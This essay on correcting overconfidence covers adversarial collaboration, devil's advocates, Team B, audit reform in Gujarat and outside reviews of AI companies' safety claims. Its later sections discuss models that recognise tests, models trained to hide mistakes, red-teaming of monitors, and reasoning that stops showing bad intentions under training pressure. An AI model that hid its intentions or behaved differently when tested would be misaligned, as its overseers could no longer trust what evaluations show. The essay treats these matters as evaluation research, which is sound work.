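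Averaging estimates takes less effort than using a template and has better evidence behind it. A company could ask at least three researchers to estimate privately how likely each explanation is, rescale their answers and take the average. It can do this before anyone knows the truth, whereas recalibration requires a record of outcomes. Brief teaching may also help. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) found that such teaching made 43 analysts' probabilities more consistent.

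Averaging won't remove a mistake that everyone shares. If all three researchers trust a faulty grader, their average will contain the same error. Spending an hour on the grid could still help here, because the analysts who used it were better at seeing which evidence mattered. The team in the example could use its grid to decide to have people read more of the answers instead of running another 500 ordinary tests, but it should get its probability some other way.

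## Does adversarial collaboration change confident minds?

Suppose a method's inventors give it a 90% chance of working and a sceptical colleague gives it 30%. Averaging gives 60%, which may be a fair estimate, but the two sides still disagree and nobody has learned anything new about the method. In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides agree in advance on a test meant to settle the dispute. So far this has rarely changed participants' minds by much, although most of them think it produced better research.

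### The procedure

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to promote adversarial collaboration. He and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about a common error in judging probabilities, and in 2001 they published a joint study of it. Barbara Mellers, who later proposed the joint test of forecasting training, was the neutral party. Researchers in other fields have since taken up the method, and *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) cites examples from economics, ecology, law and philosophy.

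The details vary, but there are usually four steps:

1. Each side states its view and shows that it can describe the other side's view fairly.
2. The two sides agree on a test and write down what each possible result would mean.
3. They appoint a neutral person whom both trust to settle disputes.
4. They publish the result together, whichever side it favours, and say where they still disagree.

In an ordinary dispute, a critic runs an experiment and the theorist then explains why it was unfair. Adversarial collaboration makes that harder because the theorist has already called the experiment fair. The critic must also sincerely hold the opposing view, which a devil's advocate may not.

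Adversarial collaboration could help by changing what the participants believe, or by producing a better test that other people can learn from even if the participants don't change their minds.

### What participants say

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed position enough.

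If these projects had produced clear winners, some of the 29 should have been on the losing side. Perhaps the losers didn't reply or didn't recognise that they had lost, or perhaps most results were mixed. One neutral party thought they were mixed, and said they tended to show that "both sides were perhaps exaggerating beforehand." That would suggest both sides were overconfident, but Isch and colleagues had no record of how confident anyone was before or after, so they couldn't check whether confidence fell.

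The participants were more positive about the research itself. Most rated it better than their other work, and nobody rated it worse. Twenty-seven said they would do another adversarial collaboration, although nine were hesitant. The researchers contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, so these opinions exclude people who abandoned one.

Some of the comments explain how the work might have improved. One team found that its choice of analysis had partly caused its dramatic disagreement with an existing model. Neutral parties could see which choices each side would have made alone, and how those choices would have led to confident but contradictory results. A safety team that designs, runs and interprets its own tests has nobody to point out how its choices affect its results.

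### Twenty-two people and the risk from AI

The best-documented attempt in AI was a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, and critics suggested they hadn't engaged with each other's arguments for long enough.

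The Institute therefore tried again with a smaller group in April and May 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI, including safety researchers, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts. The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100.

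Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that divided them. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned experts.

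| Group | Median before → after | Mean before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% → 20% | 28.4% → 23.8% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% → 0.12% | 0.54% → 0.46% |

The sceptics' estimates did not move in a clear direction, as their median rose slightly while their mean fell. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the debate may not have been the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had become more hopeful because of how governments or the public were responding to AI. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without debating.

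### How much one answer would help

No experiment can show this year whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so participants looked for questions with earlier answers that ought to change people's minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have answers by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

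The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would reach a certain conclusion by the end of 2030. It would have to conclude that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild." Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for a typical pair of opponents, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

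| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If testers found these abilities, Blake and Yael would be further apart. If testers didn't, which both think is more likely, Yael would become less worried and the gap would narrow. Combining Blake's and Yael's probabilities, the researchers expected the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by 5.35%. That figure comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, while a simple weighted average of the two gaps gives about 21.7. Either way, the best question the researchers found would leave about 95% of the disagreement.

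Learning the answers to questions on several popular topics would not have changed the typical person's estimate in either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require AI models to be tested before release. Among the questions with answers by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The typical concerned participant would have become much less worried if leading alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, but the typical sceptic's estimate would not have changed.

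### Why did so little change?

Rosenberg and colleagues don't think the two sides misunderstood each other, because by the end each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. The groups also agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction or other severe harm within the next thousand years at 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

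The two groups disagreed mostly about how fast things would happen. The typical concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the typical sceptic expected this in 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to broader differences in outlook. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for other species.

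Readers challenged this explanation in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. One said it was too early to call the disagreement a difference in outlook, because the concerned group might trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, which would look more like special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory, since there are no precedents to cite. A third comment accepted this but argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade careful forecasters is strong evidence against it.

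That last argument has some force, but the sceptics were hardly neutral. The Institute chose them partly because they had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the earlier tournament, where they had already heard some of the case for concern. Also, most evidence of skill at this kind of forecasting comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years.

There is a simpler reason to expect little movement. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because that chance alone would put their current estimate above 0.1%. Discussion can still change people's minds by revealing an argument or fact they had missed. But these participants got little new evidence about AI from each other, and neither side trusted the other's reasoning enough to defer to it.

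The project also showed that people are poor at predicting what would change their minds. After about ten minutes' thought, the typical concerned participant said the risk of catastrophe would rise to 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When the researchers asked a similar question and allowed about an hour, the typical answer was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Individual answers to the second question ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants had also said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but some later changed them because of policy news.

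This is a problem for the second step of the procedure, in which each side says what a result would mean. A safety team should spend an hour on that step, but people may still react differently when the result arrives.

None of this shows which group was overconfident. The researchers can score many of the shorter-term forecasts in 2030, but being right about AI in 2030 would be only weak evidence of being right about 2100.

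### Two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists have tried adversarial collaboration on two theories of consciousness that they could test in a laboratory. Supporters of integrated information theory say consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself as a whole, and they expect to find it mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of global workspace theory say we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part.

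Leading supporters of both theories joined neutral researchers in the Cogitate Consortium. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, more than two years before the results. It set out what each theory predicted, and the group also registered in advance what would count as a failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data so that neither side could influence the analysis.

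*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. The teams recorded brain activity in 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
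| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | At the back, and adding the front won't help | At the front too | The back revealed both the type of picture and which way a face was turned. The front revealed the type but not, reliably, the direction. |
| What happens while a picture stays on screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted. The front responded at the start, but mostly not at the end. |
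| Which areas become synchronised? | Areas within the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The front and the back, briefly | Areas within the back synchronised only briefly. The front and back did not on the main agreed measure, but did on a second one. |

Both theories therefore failed on a prediction that their supporters had agreed was important. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchronisation, which was not found, and global workspace theory's main failure was the missing response when the picture disappeared.

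Weak instruments are an unlikely explanation for the missing response. In the main analysis, none of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern of two responses, but ten electrodes elsewhere did, so the analysis could detect the pattern.

The failures did not settle the argument. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to give a verdict, and supporters of global workspace theory published their own reading of the data. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen something like this. Both theories have a mathematical or computational core, and the experiment tested only claims about where and how the brain carries it out, so a supporter can revise those claims and keep the core.

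*(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* makes a related criticism, that all three predictions were new but "quite peripheral" to the theories. Adversarial collaboration may encourage peripheral predictions. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a different adversarial collaboration, points out that every theory involved needs to make a prediction about the test. Looking for such a test can lead to a compromise that isn't central to any of the theories.

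Even so, an outsider learned more from this than they would have from another decade of separate experiments by each side on its own theory. There is now a list of failed predictions that neither side can call a caricature of its theory. The two camps have also kept working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a further test in monkeys and mice, and its co-authors include prominent supporters of both theories.

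### An agreement between a method's authors and a sceptic

Navaie argues that alignment teams should routinely try to break each other's published results, and that a safety claim should stay provisional until it has survived such attempts. Researchers did this when they defeated published defences for image classifiers, but they devised their attacks after the defences were published, so people could dispute whether the attacks were fair. A safety team could instead agree on the attack with its challengers before publishing.

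Take the team that trained a model not to deceive people and found no deception in 500 ordinary tests. The team wants to use the same training on the company's next model. A researcher from another group thinks the model has merely learned to recognise tests. They find a colleague whom both of them trust, and sign a page that says:

- **Claim:** In real use, the trained model deceives people in fewer than 1% of tasks.
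- **Test:** The neutral colleague writes 500 long tasks that look like ordinary work, in which the model makes mistakes it could hide. People who don't know what result either side expects read the answers.
- **Threshold:** The method passes if the model deceives in five tasks or fewer.
- **Check on the test:** The readers also see answers from a copy of the model that the neutral colleague has trained to hide some of its mistakes. If they don't notice, the result doesn't count for either side.
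- **Cancellation:** Only the neutral colleague can cancel the test, before seeing the results and for a reason already on the page, such as a software fault.
- **Consequence:** If the method fails, the company won't rely on it for the next model. If it passes, the sceptic will support a trial.

The check shows that the test can detect deception when it is present. The ten electrodes played the same role in the consciousness study.

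Next, they discuss how good the test is. They agree that a method that works would pass 95% of the time, since a few unlucky answers could push it over the threshold. A method that doesn't work would pass 20% of the time, mainly because the model might see through the disguise. The rest follows from the rules of probability:

| | Authors | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the method works, before the test | 90% | 30% |
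| Chance that it will pass | 88% | 43% |
| Chance that it works, if it passes | 98% | 67% |
| Chance that it works, if it fails | 36% | 3% |

The gap between them should fall from 60 percentage points to about 31 if the method passes the test and 33 if it fails, so either result would nearly halve it. They had to agree only on how informative the test was, not on how likely the method was to work. Blake and Yael's best question would have closed about 5% of their gap, because a finding about AI in 2030 is much weaker evidence about 2100 than this test is about the method.

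Suppose the model deceives in 19 of the 500 tasks. Without the agreement, the authors could say that the tasks were unrealistic, that the readers were too strict or that 4% is quite good. But they have accepted the tasks, the readers and the threshold in writing, and agreed that a failure should lower their confidence to 36%. If they still say 85% a week later, a manager can ask what they have learned that the agreement didn't cover.

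The agreement is one of the few debiasing practices that can change a decision even when the team stays just as confident, because the company has already agreed what it will do if the method fails. It can't force anyone to change their mind, and the experience of Isch's participants suggests that authors will often interpret the result in a way that suits them.

A failure would give the authors a Brier score of 0.77 on that forecast, against 0.18 for the sceptic. One score proves little, but if the company kept scores for every agreement, it could eventually see whether its inventors are usually too sure of their methods or its sceptics too doubtful.

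A full adversarial collaboration is too slow for most claims. The consciousness study took years, and Isch's participants generally found their collaborations harder than ordinary projects. A one-page agreement between colleagues might take a day or two to write, which is reasonable for a claim that a launch depends on.

### A test that both sides wrongly trust

The agreement protects against excuses for a failure. It doesn't protect against a pass that means nothing.

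Suppose the model can recognise the disguised tasks as well, so that a method that doesn't work would pass 90% of the time instead of 20%. A pass should then move the sceptic only from 30% to 31%, but she moves to 67% because she trusts the test. The authors go up to 98% when they should have stayed at about 90%. The collaboration has made both sides more overconfident, and people who see the sceptic's signature on the result will probably be more confident too.

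The check on the test may not reveal the problem. The altered copy was trained to hide mistakes and may do so whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so the readers could catch the copy and still miss the real model.

Both sides are most likely to make the same mistake when they have learned from the same papers and use the same tools, as colleagues at one company often do. Isch's participants advised choosing opponents who are respectful and open to changing their minds. A company could easily take this advice as a reason to pick a critic who shares most of the team's assumptions. For an important claim, a better choice would be someone who also has doubts about how the company tests its models, even if the agreement takes longer to negotiate.

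The sceptic might also expect the method to fail on a much more capable model, even if she accepts that it works on the current one. Both sides would then predict a pass on this test, and the result would barely affect their disagreement. They would do better to test the method on a series of increasingly capable models and agree beforehand on what sort of decline in performance would worry them.

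The two sides can at least find out whether they agree about the test. Before discussing it, each should privately write down how often they think a method that doesn't work would pass. If the authors write 20% and the sceptic writes 60%, they should improve the disguise before running the test.

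## Do devil's advocates and outside red teams correct a team's confidence?

If everyone on a team thinks its method works, a manager can assign someone to argue the other side or bring in critics from outside. These critics often improve decisions and sometimes expose false claims. But they can be overconfident too, and whoever picks them can strongly influence what they conclude.

### How independent is the critic?

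The table runs from the least independent critic to the most.

| Critic | Who chooses and pays them | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague told to object | The team's manager | Knows the work in detail | Has to get on with the team afterwards, and may not believe the objections |
| A standing internal red team | The company | Has access, practice and time | The company sets its budget and can ignore its findings |
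| An invited outside team | The company | Brings different methods and assumptions | Wants another invitation, and sees only what the company shows it |
| An outside body that the company neither chooses nor pays | A regulator or another third party | Can deliver bad news without losing business | May know little about the system, or have an agenda of its own |

A more independent critic isn't always better. A colleague may already know about a bug that an outsider would need weeks to find, and an outsider with no financial stake may still share the team's mistaken assumptions. Ideally, a company would use several kinds of critics, since they tend to miss different things.

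### A colleague told to object

In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for a small group to choose a business strategy. Some groups talked until they agreed. In others, half the members proposed a plan and the other half attacked it, as devil's advocates. In a third set, half the members built a rival plan from opposite assumptions, a method called dialectical inquiry. Both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry led to better recommendations than ordinary discussion. But people in the discussion groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

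Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups that used organised conflict produced better recommendations than their own members' average, whereas groups that sought consensus did not. Some of the benefit of organised conflict therefore seems to come from making better use of what members can already do, as when Klein's premortem got a quiet developer to mention the slow laptops.

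Other experiments had similar results. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. A 2023 review of intelligence techniques found experimental support for devil's advocacy but none for Heuer's grid. However, devil's advocacy is often compared with a weak alternative, which Valacich and Schwenk describe in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* as an "expert-based" approach without conflict. The experiments therefore show roughly that having a critic is better than having none. The strategy experiments also measured the quality of recommendations, not probabilities, so they can't show whether the groups became better calibrated.

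The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that someone playing devil's advocate can replace a real dissenter. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) contains her account of one experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people also favoured a low payment. A third person either agreed, sincerely argued for a high payment, or did so because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers scripted all the arguments and gave the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate identical ones. Participants then listed their thoughts.

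The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for what they already believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) followed this up by measuring the number and quality of people's solutions, and by varying what people knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate, including one who really held the assigned view.

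In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. It may also be partly rational for a team to give an assigned critic less weight than a sincere one. If a colleague has studied a method and sincerely doubts it, the doubt is evidence in addition to the argument. An assigned critic would have objected anyway, so the team can learn only from the argument.

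Real disagreement can also do harm. De Dreu and Weingart mention research in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed beforehand, but their own meta-analysis found that teams with more conflict over their work tended to perform worse. Poor performance may be causing the conflict, since people have more to disagree about when a project is failing.

The easiest improvement for a safety team is to look for someone who actually disagrees before assigning someone to play devil's advocate. Suppose five researchers privately estimate a method's chance of working at 95%, 90%, 90%, 85% and 60%. The manager should ask the person who said 60% to lead the criticism. If all five say 90%, an assigned critic is still worth having, but hearing the objections isn't enough. The team should judge them by whether anyone can answer them.

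### Critics who were too sure

A famous case from US intelligence shows that outside review can go wrong when sincere dissenters all disagree in the same direction. Each year, US agencies estimated the strength of Soviet nuclear forces. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, believed these estimates had been too low. In 1976 it persuaded the CIA's director, George Bush, to let outside experts study the same data as the agencies' own analysts, who became known as Team A.

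Two of the three outside teams worked on technical questions, Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), praised the give-and-take on these questions and judged that both teams had been useful. The third team, which is usually the one people mean by "Team B", studied what Soviet leaders wanted.

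Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. In *Team B* (1986), he recalls asking whether the team should judge between competing views or argue for a different one. Officials told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the official estimate. He chose most of the team's members. The Senate committee later complained that the outcome was predetermined because the members represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion."

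After about ten weeks' work, Team B concluded "beyond reasonable doubt" that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons as tools for winning a war, not just deterring one. This was a remarkably confident claim about other people's beliefs, especially from a team instructed to argue a case.

The two sides met on 5 November 1976. The CIA sent young analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to debate generals, professors and senior officials. One question left an analyst speechless. Pipes himself thought the analysts would have felt intimidated even with a better case, so Team B's victory in the debate was poor evidence that it was right. He says the CIA then revised its estimate until it agreed with Team B on every essential point. The Senate committee rejected a newspaper's claim that the estimate had been completely reversed.

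Much of the later evidence counts against Team B. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a 1968 Soviet defence ministry study showing that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. The interviews also indicate that the high command wanted to avoid using nuclear weapons at "all costs." Former officials may have wanted to look peaceful in hindsight, but the 1968 study predates Team B by eight years. According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, the historian Anne Hessing Cahn found that growth in Soviet military spending was starting to slow just as Team B wrote of an "intense military buildup."

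The official analysts weren't right either. William Burr of the National Security Archive, which released the interviews, says that Team A also misunderstood Soviet thinking. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) says the CIA tended to underestimate the growth of Soviet forces in the 1970s and then overestimated the threat in the 1980s. Team B had a point when it said that past estimates had been too low and accused analysts of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But it mistakenly treated the weakness of the CIA's argument as proof of the opposite conclusion.

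Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members who doubted the official conclusion, because the purpose was to find out whether the data could support a different one. He pointed out that a similar exercise in 1962 would have needed sceptics of the "missile gap," the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had criticised the exercise without trying to decide who was right, although accuracy matters most in an estimate.

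Moynihan's defence is reasonable if readers treat the panel's report as one side's best case, but a one-sided panel is a bad way to get a verdict. Suppose a panel of hawks had a 95% chance of concluding that Soviet leaders planned to win a nuclear war if this was true, and an 80% chance if it was false. Someone who initially thought the claim was 50% likely should move only to 54% on hearing the panel's conclusion. The panel's arguments may deserve more weight than its conclusion, because other people can check them.

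An AI company could make the same mistake with a panel of committed pessimists, or of academics who were always likely to approve. The Senate committee recommended that future panels include a broad range of views. Asking critics for probabilities and scoring them the same way as the team's would also help. For example, a red team that calls a monitor "useless" should have to estimate how many attacks will get past the monitor.

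### Who pays the auditor?

Team B gave its sponsors the gloomier estimate they wanted. Reviewers of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat likewise gave the factories the more favorable assessments they wanted.

Gujarat required certain heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average audit cost the plant about 24,000 rupees, but the measurements alone would have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably skipping some of them.

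Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of a better system. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, averaging 45,000 rupees, whatever they found.
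3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants in the old system. The study's estimates imply these results:

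| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 29 | 5 |

So under the old system, at least a third of the readings that auditors passed should have failed. The figures for fine particles in the air were even worse: auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. Auditors also put 73% of plants just below the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good, when only 19% were actually there.

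Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network that Duflo and colleagues belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was only slightly above. Honest reports changed what plants did when a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

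This is much stronger evidence than anything from Team B, and it clearly passes the fourth test, a change in action. But it is mostly evidence about honesty rather than overconfidence. Calibration training would not have helped, because an auditor who invents a reading isn't overconfident in it, and the regulator already distrusted the audits.

The trial also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers tested them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without checks, for example, auditors might take a higher fee and report no more accurately. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years if auditors and checkers start to collude.

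Gujarat adopted much of the new system. In January 2015 its regulator introduced random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks by academics, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research.

### What could an AI company copy?

A company could adopt some of these features without waiting for a law. It could agree on a reviewer's fee in advance, pay it regardless of what the reviewer finds, and let the reviewer publish. It could also have a second group repeat a random fifth of the tests without telling the first group which ones.

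Rewarding reviewers for accuracy is hard when nobody can directly check the answer, such as whether a model is secretly pursuing a goal. The company could instead plant known flaws in some of the systems it gives reviewers, for example by training a model to sabotage certain tasks, and pay a bonus for each flaw found. It would also need to include systems with no known flaws and penalize false alarms, so that reviewers couldn't earn the bonus by calling every system dangerous.

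A company has only partial control over whether its reviewers are assigned at random. It could publish a list of qualified reviewers and let an outsider draw a name, but the company would still write the list and could cancel the arrangement after one bad report. It would be better for several companies to pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the reviewers, though a company that disliked its results could still leave.

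Only a regulator, or someone with similar legal power, can force an unwilling company to accept a reviewer, give the reviewer access and act on the findings. Even legal power doesn't guarantee full participation. About 30% of the plants in the trial filed no audit report in a given year, and under the old system the plants that didn't take part seem to have included especially dirty ones. A voluntary scheme for AI would probably have lower participation, and the missing companies might be the ones that most needed a review.

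A regulator also has to use the reports. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2016), manufacturers complained in court that Gujarat's regulator had never used their audits. The court kept the audits and ordered the regulator to act on them.

Randomly assigning auditors may not transfer well to AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and their standardised measurements took about a day per visit. Far fewer groups can examine a leading AI model, and each would need time to learn how it works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where learning about a client is expensive, an auditor could keep the same client for more than a year before another takes over. For AI, that seems more sensible than drawing an auditor at random for every model.

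### What does it mean when a red team finds nothing?

Even honest, well-paid and independent reviewers miss things. What their result supports depends on the claim.

A single successful attack refutes a company's claim that no attack can get past its monitor, but not a claim that the monitor catches 95% of attacks, which allows for some successes. To test the 95% figure, the red team would have to try a fair sample of attacks and count how many got through.

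A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret. It supports the claim only as far as the team would have found a flaw if there had been one. Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance that its monitor has no serious flaw. If it does have one, the red team has a chance d of finding it. Assuming the red team raises no false alarms, the chance that the monitor is sound after a clean result is:

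0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − d))

| Chance that the red team would find a serious flaw | Chance that the monitor is sound, if the team finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 63% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 94% |

The company could truthfully announce in all three cases that "an outside red team found no serious flaws," but in the top row, that announcement should hardly change anyone's mind.

The chance of finding a flaw depends on the team's skill, time and access. A red team with a 20% chance of finding a given flaw in each week of work would find it 59% of the time in four weeks and 89% in ten. After ten weeks without a failure, the company could be 93% sure that the monitor is sound.

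But suppose the team can't find half of all serious flaws, perhaps because they show up only in the model's internal workings and the company has given the team only a chat window. Ten weeks without a failure would then justify only 73% confidence, and more time could never raise it above 75%. The company would learn more by granting better access or hiring a team with different skills than by extending the test. Outsiders broke many published defences for image classifiers by designing attacks that the inventors hadn't tried.

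Ordinary testing has a similar limit. If a model deceives nobody in 500 randomly chosen conversations, the company can be 95% confident that the model deceives in fewer than about 0.6% of conversations of that type. That bound doesn't apply when a user is trying to make the model deceive, or to types of tasks the company didn't test.

A company can roughly estimate a red team's ability by planting flaws and counting how many the team finds. If the team finds seven of ten, its chance of finding a real flaw might be around 70%, but it is probably lower because the company can plant only the kinds of flaw it has thought of.

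Two red teams working separately can provide another estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose one finds ten flaws and the other finds eight, with four in common. The second team found four of the first team's ten, so it seems to find about 40% of the flaws. If its eight are 40% of the total, there are about 20 flaws, and since the teams have found 14 between them, about six remain. The real number is probably higher, because some flaws are easy for everyone to spot, which inflates the overlap.

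The developers will naturally fix the 14 flaws and feel more confident in the system. A little more confidence is justified if the fixes work, but they should still expect at least six more flaws, which they can easily overlook after making so many repairs.

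## What have reviewers found when they checked AI companies' safety claims?

Alignment researchers rarely report an outside check of their work. None of the ten papers that Navaie read cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside red-team study of its main claim. With such a small sample, the true share of papers with a check could be as high as 28%. The count also misses checks that came after publication, like the attacks that broke many defences for image classifiers. But such checks may come too late for a company that wants to use a new method next month.

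Some AI companies have let outsiders examine their safety claims about their models. In the best-documented case, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times since 2025. METR has usually accepted Anthropic's conclusion but doubted parts of the argument for it.

A reviewer's agreement with a company's safety claim is less reassuring if it doesn't come from the company's evidence. Suppose a reviewer is already 95% sure that a new model can't cause a catastrophe, because similar models have done no serious harm. If the evidence in the company's report would look just as good for a dangerous model, reading it should leave her at 95%, so the report has given her no reason to agree. For a much more capable model she might start at 60%, and the same argument would leave her there too.

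These reviews can show which errors outsiders found and what the company did about them, but not whether outside scrutiny makes a company better calibrated. Nobody knows the true level of risk, so a company's estimate of "very low" can't be checked for accuracy. No similar company wrote the same reports without reviewers, so there is also nothing to compare the reviewed reports with.

### The 2025 pilot

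Anthropic wrote its first sabotage risk report as practice for a future requirement of its safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of Claude Opus 4 acting on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. This conclusion relied on three general claims: the model made too many mistakes on long tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing something complicated, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

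METR and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the drafts. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal team's review. Bowman and colleagues report that both groups accepted the level of risk but doubted some of the evidence and reasoning. The reviews weren't independent, since Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal one near the start. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if METR had reached its view before seeing that draft.

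METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work. METR's staff saw the unredacted report and samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and they could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument seemed to need.

The checklist led to the most useful discovery, which concerned the reasoning that models like Opus 4 write out before they answer. People can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and their absence is then only weak evidence that the model has none. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated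 further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible.

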